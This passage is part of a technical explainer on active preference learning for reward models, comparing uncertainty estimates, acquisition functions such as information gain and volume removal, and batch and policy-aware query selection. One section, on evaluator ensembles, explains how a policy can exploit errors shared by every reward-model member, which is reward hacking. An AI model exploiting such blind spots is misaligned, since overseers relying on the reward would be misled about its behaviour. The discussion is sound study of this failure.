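where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how narrow the distribution was before any answers. The covariance of the weights is the inverse of H. Take a single feature with λ = 1 and d = 1. Four answers to questions at 50% raise H from 1 to 2 and halve the variance. If the model already predicts 99%, the same reduction takes about a hundred answers.

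In the language model that Cercola and colleagues used, the last layer has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries. If H covered all 70 million of the model's weights, it would have about five quadrillion. Even the smaller H requires a pass through all earlier answers after each update, because every p changes. RewardUQ avoids this pass by leaving out the factor p·(1 − p), but then an obvious comparison narrows the posterior as much as a close one.

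This approach measures none of the uncertainty in the layers below. If those layers assign the same features to a clean table and to a napkin spread over the crumbs, d is zero and the learner has no reason to ask which is better. The quality of the features therefore matters a lot. In RewardUQ, methods that kept the lower layers fixed did worse than the others when they started from a general language model, and much better when they started from one already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. No method was best in every setting, and the choice of starting model had more effect than most other choices.

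### A posterior over 200 directions

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimate uncertainty about the weights in every layer but restrict the directions in which those weights can vary. Their usual reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units. The 4,096 weights between those layers alone would need a covariance table of nearly 17 million entries. They first trained the network on eight answers and saved 200 snapshots of its weights during training. The directions in which the weights changed define a 200-dimensional space, whose covariance table has 40,000 entries.

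An extended Kalman filter updates this posterior. Engineers use such filters to track a hidden quantity, such as a robot's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the set of 200 coordinates, and each answer is a measurement:

new mean = old mean + K·(answer − predicted probability)

The gain K is large for coordinates that are still uncertain and affect the prediction. The filter then shrinks the covariance and discards the answer, whereas the other methods in the comparison retrained on all the data so far. The update is sensitive to its noise settings. If they give each answer too much weight, the predictions improve for a few questions and then get worse.

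Zhou and Biyik tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks. For each task, a program that sometimes answered wrongly was asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. They measured how quickly each reward model learned to predict the answers to 3,000 other comparisons. With actively chosen questions, the filter beat a five-member ensemble, dropout and a Laplace approximation of the whole network, and it matched MCMC applied to the last layer. The filter took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for MCMC.

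Choosing the questions had a much smaller benefit. For the filter, chosen questions beat random ones by 0.01 on this measure, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). For the ensemble, the gain was 0.12. With chosen questions, the filter was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble, so the filter with random questions was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones, and a better reward model helped more than better questions. When the answers came from crowd workers instead of a program, choosing the questions didn't help any method. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian can't represent. The differences between methods also largely disappeared when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards.

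### Few answers, and members that are too alike

A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, the person agrees with about 80% of the preferences it predicts with 80% confidence. In RewardUQ, models trained on about 62,000 comparisons were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. An active learner starts with far fewer answers. Uncertainty estimates would help it most at that stage, but they are also least reliable then, because a network with thousands of weights can fit eight answers perfectly and still make overconfident predictions about everything else. Zhou and Biyik suggest that such overfitting may explain why the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods did so much worse than theirs at first.

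Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A model that predicts 50% for every comparison is perfectly calibrated if the person picks the first clip half the time, but its predictions don't help choose which comparison to ask about next.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found a less extreme case of this in an early test on language models. Its reward models learned which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. To build an ensemble, Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and trained every copy in full on its own random half of the comparisons. The learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and requested the human label for the most promising one, up to 4,096 labels in total.

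They tried three selection rules, including one that picked the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most. None was significantly better than random choice. To find out why, they replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. The models' overall predictions were well calibrated. But the correlation between the members' disagreement and the actual error was only 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error.

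Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble members were too similar, because they had all started from the same pretrained network. They also noted that a fixed pool may contain few very informative pairs, and that random questions may already do well on a task as narrow as summarisation. They extrapolated that thousands of members might be enough. A later ensemble for the language model Gemma had 100.

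### Errors that all members share

More members can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement can measure. In the simplest version of their analysis, the error of each member is a shared part c plus an independent part u of its own. With J members,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

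expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1) / J

The second line doesn't include the error that all members share. If every member gives 8 points to a table with a napkin over the crumbs, and the person would give it 2, the disagreement is zero even though the error is 6.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation on the scores alone can detect this, because the scores would be the same if the person really valued the napkin at 8. Only outside evidence can separate the two cases, and in active learning that means an answer from the person. A learner that asks only where its members disagree won't ask about the napkin, but one that also asks some random questions might.

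The shared part of the error can be large. When Afrin and Shihab tested real language reward models, averaging four judges reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.56, and averaging even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce the error only as much as 1.8 independent ones would. These figures are rough because Afrin and Shihab had to use another learned judge to measure true quality. Random noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by the other four, and any mistake it shares with them goes undetected.

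Gleave and Irving proposed training several smaller language models from scratch, so that the members of the ensemble differ before they see any preferences. Afrin and Shihab cite supporting experiments from 2023 by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which ensembles were more useful when their members had differed before reward training. Even then, all the members shared some errors, which a policy could still exploit.

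## Scoring a question by how much its answer would teach

A posterior or an ensemble gives many predictions for each candidate question, one from each reward function it contains. To choose a question, the learner combines each question's predictions into a single score, using a formula called an acquisition function.

Suppose only two reward functions still fit the earlier answers, and both are equally likely. Under the first, the person mainly wants the table cleaned quickly, and under the second, quietly. The learner can ask about three pairs of clips:

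- Query A shows two nearly identical sweeps. Both reward functions give the first clip a 50% chance of being preferred.
- Query B compares a fast, noisy sweep with a slow, quiet one. One reward function gives the fast sweep a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%.
- Query C compares a sweep that is much faster and slightly quieter with a slower, slightly louder one. The two reward functions give the faster sweep 90% and 60%.

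The answer to query A can't help decide between the reward functions. The answer to query B probably will, and the answer to query C might help a little.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If the person prefers the first clip with probability p, the entropy of the answer in bits is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes/no answer is 1 bit when "yes" has a probability of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.08 bits at 99%, and 0 when the answer is certain. Entropy also measures uncertainty about the reward function. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits.

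The mutual information between two unknown quantities is the average amount by which learning one lowers the entropy of the other. Between an answer and the reward function, it is the information gain:

information gain = H(reward function) − average H(reward function once the answer is known)

Either answer to query B moves the odds between the two reward functions from even to 9:1. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. In query C, the person picks the faster sweep with a probability of 75%, which only moves the odds to 60:40 and leaves 0.97 bits. The other answer is less likely but more informative, moving the odds to 20:80 and leaving 0.72 bits. On average, 0.91 bits remain, so the gain is 0.09 bits. Query A leaves the odds even, so its gain is 0.

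Calculating the gain this way takes a lot of computing, because the learner has to work out a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate. With 7,000 candidate comparisons, that means 14,000 updates to choose one question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The answer teaches as much about the reward function as the reward function would teach about the answer, so

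information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

where p is the prediction of one reward function and p̄ is the average prediction. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the derivation. The information gain is the average logarithm of how much an answer multiplies the probability of a reward function. By Bayes' rule, this factor equals the probability that the reward function gave to the answer, divided by the average probability. The logarithm of the ratio then splits into the two entropies.

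The second form needs only the predictions the learner already has. For query B it gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and for query C it gives 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09, the same as before. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It favours questions where the average prediction is uncertain but each reward function's own prediction is confident.

With an ensemble, the averages are taken over its members. A Gaussian process contains infinitely many reward functions, so the second average becomes an integral with no exact formula. Houlsby and colleagues replaced the entropy curve with a similar bell-shaped curve, which gives a closed formula with an error of at most about 0.3%. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) used a formula of the same form to score comparisons of robot trajectories in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning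 and Optimization*.

### Four acquisition functions

Learners that ask for comparisons commonly use one of four scores:

predictive entropy = H(p̄)

variance of the predicted preference = average of (p − p̄)²

expected volume removal = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

| | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the two reward functions | 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 90%, 60% |
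| Predictive entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Variance of the predicted preference | 0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Expected volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Predictive entropy and expected volume removal rank the useless query A equal to B and above C. Both depend only on the average prediction and peak when it is 50%, so they always rank two-clip queries in the same order. They give a 50% prediction the same score whether the person is indifferent between the clips or the learner is uncertain about what the person wants.

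The four scores differ only in how they treat noise in the answers. If the person never made mistakes, every prediction p would be 0 or 1, and all four would rank the questions identically. Predictive entropy also works well when every question is equally noisy, as in some regression problems, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. But comparisons are noisiest when the two clips are equally good. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a classifier that used predictive entropy kept asking about the noisiest items.

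Variance and information gain rank the three queries the same way but can rank others differently. Predictions of 55% and 45% have the same variance as predictions of 99% and 89%, but the information gain is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.037 bits for the second. With the first pair, either answer only shifts the odds between the two reward functions to 55:45. With the second, the unlikely answer shifts the odds by a factor of 11, because its probability is 1% under one reward function and 11% under the other.

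### Removing volume

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced volume removal to learn how people want a car to drive. Its learner modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features and kept a distribution over the possible weights. In simulated driving, it approached the true reward faster than learners that didn't choose their questions.

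The "volume" is the total probability of all the reward functions. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability of that answer if the function were correct. The total is then less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Normally the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 again, but the score uses the total before rescaling.

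Suppose the person picks the fast sweep in query B. The probability of the first reward function falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and that of the second falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The answer removes half of the volume, nearly all of it from the second reward function. In query A, both probabilities fall from 0.5 to 0.25. This also removes half of the volume, but rescaling restores both probabilities to their original 0.5.

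Sadigh and colleagues' version scores a question by the smaller of the volumes its two answers would remove. The three queries then score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so their ranking doesn't change.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argued that volume removal can lead a robot to ask questions that people can't answer. Their example is a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, which considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Splitting the range in half removes the most volume, so the robot might show the person reaches at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

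In the extreme case, a question shows the same trajectory K times. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question has a higher expected volume removal than this one, which scores 1 − 1/K. For two clips this is 0.5, the score of query A. Volume removal had still worked in practice, which they attributed to imperfect optimisation. The search tends to stop at a question that scores well but below the maximum, and that question may be more informative. Information gain gives identical options a score of zero, the lowest possible, and takes about the same amount of computing.

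The proof relies on the probabilities of the possible answers adding up to 1, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses an approximation to speed up calculations. It gives both answers a probability of 1 when the clips are identical, so identical clips would have a volume removal score of 0. The flaw therefore comes from combining volume removal with a realistic model of noise, and changing either one can remove it.

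Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random sets of reward weights, and a program answered comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model. The learner picked its questions from 500,000 random pairs. With information gain, the learned weights got closer to the true ones in fewer questions on all four tasks.

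The simulated person also made fewer mistakes under information gain, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. The difference was largest in the early questions. Random questions led to only slightly more mistakes than information gain did, so volume removal seems to have produced unusually hard questions.

Another remedy is to let the person answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues modelled this with a threshold δ, which makes the person less likely to choose a clip unless it is clearly better:

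P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A preferred) · P(B preferred)

With δ = 1, the person calls two identical clips "about equal" 46% of the time. If one clip is better by 3 points, this falls to 10%. Allowing the "about equal" answer reduced wrong answers to 2.0–2.8 per run under volume removal and 1.1–1.7 under information gain. Volume removal still produced more "about equal" answers, roughly 11 per run compared with 6 to 9 under information gain.

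Adding the third answer, "about equal", improves volume removal but doesn't fix it. A pair of identical clips no longer gets the highest score, but it still scores 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.67, even though its information gain is zero. The "about equal" answers also helped the learner, since learning slowed on three of the four tasks when Bıyık and colleagues discarded them.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 information gain questions and 15 volume removal questions in random order, without the "about equal" option. People rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also found fewer of the information gain pairs indistinguishable, and this difference was significant for driving and tossing. After these two tasks, they watched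 one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The study didn't include random questions, so it shows that information gain is better than volume removal but not how much better it is than choosing questions at random.

### What the score takes for granted

Information gain depends on how the learner models the person's mistakes. Suppose one reward function prefers the first clip by half a point and the other prefers the second by half a point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they predict that the person will choose the first clip with probability 62% and 38%, and the information gain is 0.04 bits. If the learner assumes that the person can notice differences one-tenth as large, the probabilities become 99.3% and 0.7%, and the gain appears to be 0.94 bits. A learner that overestimates the person's accuracy will therefore again choose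 questions that the person finds hard to answer.

The score also accounts for only one question at a time. Finding the best sequence of questions takes too much computing in general, so the learner picks the best next question, waits for the answer and repeats. The 2019 paper included a proof that this shortcut would come close to the best sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, dropped that claim. They explain that such a guarantee requires that earlier answers never make a question more valuable on average, and information gain lacks this property. Volume removal has a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, so it is a poor guide to what the learner has learned.

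If the learner is 99% sure of the first reward function, query B is worth only 0.02 bits. If the person then gives the unexpected answer, the odds fall from 99:1 to 11:1 and the value of asking again rises to 0.18 bits. A learner that is confident and wrong may therefore avoid the questions that would correct it.

### Choosing ten questions at once

Choosing each question after the previous answer can be slow. In one of the user studies by Bıyık and colleagues, the next question took about 45 seconds to appear, and several participants complained. The learner can instead choose a batch of, say, ten questions and update the reward model once it has all ten answers. Several people can also answer at the same time. However, the learner has to choose the tenth question without knowing the other nine answers, so it usually needs more questions in total.

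Taking the ten highest-scoring questions doesn't work well. Similar clips get similar scores, so if comparing a fast sweep with a quiet one scores highest, many small variations on that comparison will score almost as high. In the example, asking query B once is worth 0.53 bits, but asking it twice is worth 0.74, not 1.06. Ten copies can't be worth more than 1 bit, because that is the total uncertainty in the example.

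Ideally the learner would choose the ten questions whose answers together give the most information. But Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, calculate that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200, and each set has 1,024 possible combinations of answers. So they compare several approximations, all of which start from a shortlist of the 200 highest-scoring questions out of 500,000.

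Most of these methods describe a question by the difference between its two clips' features, such as speed and distance from the edge, and treat questions with similar differences as near duplicates. One method sorts the shortlist into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. A variant clusters only the questions on the outer boundary of the shortlist, so the questions it picks are further apart. Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

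The most elaborate method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets with varied members. For two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the weight of the pair in the simplest version is

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

Two nearly identical questions that each score 0.53 and have a similarity of 0.95 get a combined weight of 0.008. A pair with scores of 0.53 and 0.30 and a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.025, so the method ranks that pair higher even though one of its questions scores much lower. The method builds the batch one question at a time, adding the question that most increases the weight of the whole set.

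Swapping the two clips in a question reverses the sign of every feature difference, so a similarity measure can rate the original and swapped versions as very different even though they are equivalent. A learner can avoid this by putting the clips of every question in a consistent order before comparing questions.

Biyik and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions each. The simulated person made no mistakes and answered 60 comparisons, or 90 for the spacecraft-landing task. The determinantal method learned the reward weights fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on spacecraft landing. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions was the worst method overall. All the batch methods took about three seconds per question.

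Choosing questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per question on the four tasks where it was practical. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these times with those of the batch methods favours the batch methods, because the one-at-a-time method had to construct its clips from scratch while the others chose from a prepared collection. They also suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since the first few answers are the most informative.

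### Questions about what demonstrations left open

A learner can often start with a few demonstrations. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, a learner did as well with one demonstration and 10 comparisons as with no demonstrations and 20 to 35 comparisons. But on the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the learner learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than with one, because poor demonstrations made it confident in the wrong reward.

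*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem of a robot that is confident but wrong. A person showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then conclude that distance from people hardly matters. Because the robot is confident in this conclusion, questions about it have low information gain, and the robot wastes its early questions.

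Their method leaves the acquisition function alone and changes the distribution it starts from. An earlier method by the same researchers examines the demonstrations and detects which features the person neglected, and a language model picks out features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The new method then adjusts the weights in three ways:

- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps what the demonstrations taught.
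- For neglected features, it discards that information and treats all weights as equally likely.
- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it keeps the weight close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when comparing the clips.

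Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup of coffee. Each run began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The score was the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned reward rated highest. The new starting distribution raised this score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The method also beat a learner that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept the misleading information from the demonstrations.

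In a study with 12 people, the new starting distribution and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001), and they helped more together than separately. People found the questions easier with explanations but didn't significantly prefer having them. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the list is wrong. In the simulations, the robot did worse at first when it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, because it discarded useful information.

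Explanations can also do harm if the robot keeps using them. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. A person who pays attention only to the distance from people never reveals how much it matters compared with the distance from the laptop. One participant in the study was also unsure how much weight to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest asking about more features as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

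## Asking only what bears on the choice of policy

An answer can teach the learner a lot about the reward function without helping it choose a policy. Information gain about the reward measures everything an answer reveals about it, including the value of things that every good policy would do anyway.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gathers food for a person. It can take four steps in a small maze that contains a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear, and it can ask the person to rate any of them. More food is always better, which leaves two plausible policies: one collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn. The robot would need all four ratings to learn the whole reward function, but it needs only two, for the apple and the corn, to choose between these policies. The cherry adds the same amount to both, and the pear adds nothing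 to either.

As noted earlier, a policy's return weights each state's reward by how often the policy is expected to visit that state. These weights are called state-visitation frequencies. If we ignore discounting and list the foods as cherry, apple, corn and pear, the two policies have the frequencies

f₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)

f₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0)

f₁ − f₂ = (0, 1, −1, 0)

so their returns differ by the apple's reward minus the corn's. Suppose the robot's uncertainty about each food is independent and has a variance of 1, and the person's ratings contain no noise. The variance of the difference in return is then

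before any question: 1 + 1 = 2

after a rating for the cherry: 2

after a rating for the apple: 1

after ratings for the apple and the corn: 0

A rule that looks only at how uncertain each rating is would score all four foods equally.

Asking about the cherry becomes slightly useful if the robot expects people who like cherries to like apples too. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, a rating for the cherry reduces the variance of the difference between the apple and the corn from 2 to 1.75. The best question would be how much better the apple is than the corn, because one noise-free answer would reduce that variance to 0.

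### Information Directed Reward Learning

The learner could ask the question whose answer reveals most about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against this. The learner would need a probability for every possible policy, and there are far too many. It might also use questions to compare policies that are almost equally good. If two routes around the table earn 10.0 and 10.1, finding out which is better is hardly worth the person's time.

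Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, looks at differences in return among a few policies instead:

1. The learner draws several reward functions from its posterior.
2. It trains a policy for each one. These candidate policies would each be best if the corresponding reward function were correct.
3. It runs the candidates to estimate their state-visitation frequencies.
4. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
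5. It asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.
6. It updates the reward model and repeats. At the end, it trains a final policy on the average of the posterior.

The first two steps, a technique called Thompson sampling, keep clearly inferior policies out of the comparison. Even if a policy's return is very uncertain, these steps will not select it if another policy is better under every plausible reward function.

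With a Gaussian process as the reward model, the calculation in steps 4 and 5 is short. If v is the difference between two policies' visitation frequencies and Σ is the covariance table of the rewards, then

Var(G(π₁) − G(π₂)) = vᵀ·Σ·v

The learner picks the pair of policies with the largest variance, then the question that would reduce that variance the most. The remaining variance doesn't depend on the answer, so the learner needn't consider each possible answer. For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues used a neural network with a Laplace approximation of its last layer. They also kept three candidate policies and continued training them, because retraining from scratch after every answer would take too long.

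Measuring uncertainty about the policy can also lead the learner to request demonstrations that don't help it choose an action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the learner assumes that the demonstrator chooses good actions more often than bad ones. In one state, the learner knows which action is best but not its exact reward, so it can't tell whether the demonstrator would choose that action 80% or 99% of the time. An older score counts this as high uncertainty about the policy. The learner therefore requests a demonstration there, although no answer would change its choice of action, and neglects another state where it doesn't know the best action.

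### Corridors, cars and running robots

Lindner and colleagues got their clearest results in the corridor task mentioned earlier, which they ran with a four-legged robot called Ant as well as the swimming robot. The corridor had 13 cells and the reward model had three weights for each, so 20 ratings of short clips couldn't determine all 39 weights. The regret after 20 ratings was:

| | Swimmer | Ant |
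|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Ordinary information gain did slightly worse than random choice. It spread its questions along the whole corridor, while the new method began with clips near the start and moved on as the policy learned to travel further. Every method chose from clips recorded by the same exploration policy, so the difference comes from how each method selected clips.

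However, the method took about 40 hours per run, while the others took two to three. Training the candidate policies only once reduced this to about 20 hours for Swimmer and 10 for Ant, but also removed much of the method's advantage.

In the driving simulation, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues point out that this environment is simple. Another likely reason is that every available question compared two policies that were each optimal for some reward function, which left fewer questions about irrelevant behaviour for ordinary information gain to select.

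They also tried the neural network version on eight standard control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 1,400 comparisons per run. On average, it learned good policies faster than choosing questions at random or by ordinary information gain. Results varied by task. The method clearly won with a one-legged hopping robot, roughly tied with a two-legged walker, and lost to random questions on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the loss, because HalfCheetah was the only task on which they had tuned the method's settings. Each task had only five runs. The method could also choose from clips of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. It usually did worse without those clips, so part of the average gain came from having better clips to choose from.

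Each of these runs took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods. At four seconds per comparison, a person could answer all 1,400 questions in about an hour and a half. Saving a fraction of that time doesn't justify 60 extra hours of computing unless the answers are expensive, for example because a specialist has to study each recording.

### Other rules that take the policy into account

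Several other rules also choose questions by their bearing on behaviour, but they optimise different things:

| Rule | Preferred question | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Information Directed Reward Learning | Tells most about the difference in return between two plausible policies | Training a few candidate policies |
| Expected policy divergence | Would change the current policy most | Training a policy for every candidate question |
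| Maximum regret | Compares two plausible policies that do badly by each other's reward function | Finding the best path for every sampled reward function |
| Reward-metric alignment | Leaves the remaining reward functions most alike by a chosen measure | Comparing pairs of sampled reward functions |
| Policy-aligned selection | Concerns what the current policy does | Almost none |

Daniel and colleagues, who used ratings to train a robot hand to grasp, proposed a rule called expected policy divergence. In the version that Lindner and colleagues tested, the learner assumes a favourable answer to a candidate question, refits the reward model, trains a new policy and measures how much it differs from the current one. Choosing one question from 7,000 candidates would take 7,000 training runs, so Lindner and colleagues could use the rule only in small environments.

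A large change in the policy may also bring little improvement. If the robot can walk around the table in either direction for almost the same return, a tiny change in the estimated reward can reverse its route. In grid mazes with randomly placed walls and objects, expected policy divergence produced worse policies than Information Directed Reward Learning did.

Maximum regret comes from *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020). The paper represents a person's preferences as weights in a cost function and observes that many different weights lead to the same best path. When 3,000 sets of weights were drawn at random for a driving task, their distances from the true weights were spread evenly, but the costs of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. Much of what a learner could find out about the weights would therefore not change how the car drives.

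Their rule looks for two likely sets of weights whose best paths are bad choices for each other. Suppose two sets fit the earlier answers equally well. If the person mainly dislikes delay, a fast sweep costs 10 and a quiet sweep costs 15. If the person mainly dislikes noise, the fast sweep costs 24 and the quiet one costs 12. The score for comparing the two sweeps is

0.5 × 0.5 × (15/10 + 24/12) = 0.875

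The factors of 0.5 are the probabilities of the two sets of weights, and each ratio is the cost of the wrong sweep divided by the cost of the right one. If both sets had the same best path, each ratio would be 1 and the score would fall to 0.5, its minimum for these probabilities.

Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret rule with information gain over 10 questions, using 200 simulated people per task. The two did equally well overall on a driving task with four features. With more features, three quarters of the maximum-regret runs were close to the best path after eight questions, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. The gap was largest for a mobile robot crossing a building with 18 areas that the person wanted it to use or avoid. Nearly all the maximum-regret runs had found the best path after five questions, while the average path with information gain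 was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight. The two rules learned the weights equally badly on that task, so comparing the weights would not have shown this difference.

Maximum regret also produced easier questions, because it pairs paths whose costs differ a lot. In the driving task with four features, the average chance of a correct answer was 94% with maximum regret and 84% with information gain.

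Lindner and colleagues got worse results from maximum regret in their own driving experiments. They had replaced the ratio of costs with a difference, since ratios make no sense when rewards can be negative. They couldn't find out whether this or another detail was responsible because Wilde and colleagues hadn't released their code. The rule is also limited to comparing complete trajectories that are each optimal for some reward function. Bıyık notes that when such trajectories are easy to find, the rule takes less computing than information gain because it doesn't have to consider each possible answer.

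### Asking about what the policy does now

Asking only about recent behaviour takes much less computation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and continue to learn from it. If the learner also draws its questions from this buffer, many will be about the behaviour of earlier policies. For example, a person may be asked to compare ways of falling over when the robot has already learned to walk.

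*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) named this problem and demonstrated it in a simple navigation task. A simulated agent had to cross a square from one corner to the other and could ask only eight questions, each comparing two five-step segments. The researchers chose the segments at random, by ensemble disagreement, or from the agent's latest experience. The first two methods often picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited, and the agent learned much faster with recent segments.

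Their full method keeps the 10 latest trajectories for most tasks and draws questions from them at random. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure uncertainty. They compared it with PEBBLE, a widely used system from 2021 that chose questions from the whole buffer by ensemble disagreement. With 100 comparisons, a simulated walking robot scored 803 with the new method and 389 with PEBBLE, compared with 949 when trained on the true reward. For opening a drawer, the success rates after 3,000 comparisons were 65% with the new method and 58% with PEBBLE, but both varied by more than 40 percentage points across five runs, so this difference is weak evidence that the new method is better.

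The full method also changed how the learner uses its data, training more on recent experience and cutting each compared pair into many shorter pairs. But in a separate test on three tasks, Hu and colleagues improved PEBBLE considerably by adding only the restriction on questions.

In another test, they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, hoping to find unfamiliar behaviour that earned a high reward, but performance fell. This is evidence against asking about old behaviour. It doesn't settle whether to ask about new behaviour, because the old behaviour in the buffer came mostly from worse policies. In their method, new behaviour came from the reinforcement learning algorithm, which rewards some randomness in the policy. When they removed that incentive, the policies did worse.

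They support the restriction with a bound on the error in the estimated value of the current policy:

error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the reward model in the states the policy visits, and α is the error from estimating long-term value with limited training. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the value. The bound applies only to the learner's estimate of its current policy's value, not to its estimates for better policies it has yet to try.

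Segments can also be too recent. With only five stored trajectories, the two segments in a question can be too similar for the answer to be informative. With 50, many trajectories are out of date, and Hu and colleagues found no improvement on one task with a four-legged robot.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, select by relevance instead of age. For each stored trajectory, their learner adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions:

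O = log π(a₀ | s₀) + log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

It then favours trajectories with above-average totals, so an old trajectory remains eligible if the current policy might still produce it. The researchers argue that the next policy update depends on the states the current policy visits, so estimating the reward better in other states won't improve that update.

The learner cuts these trajectories into pairs of segments and removes the pairs for which every ensemble member predicts the same winner. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted preference. For example, if three reward models give the first segment a 90%, 60% and 40% chance of being preferred, the gap is 50 points. It then groups similar pairs and asks about one from each group.

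This method did better than Hu and colleagues' method and PEBBLE on most of the seven control tasks, though it did slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' method on a running task. On a door-opening task, it matched the other methods' final performance with about 2,760 questions, while they used almost all the questions they were allowed. Removing any of the three criteria made the results worse.

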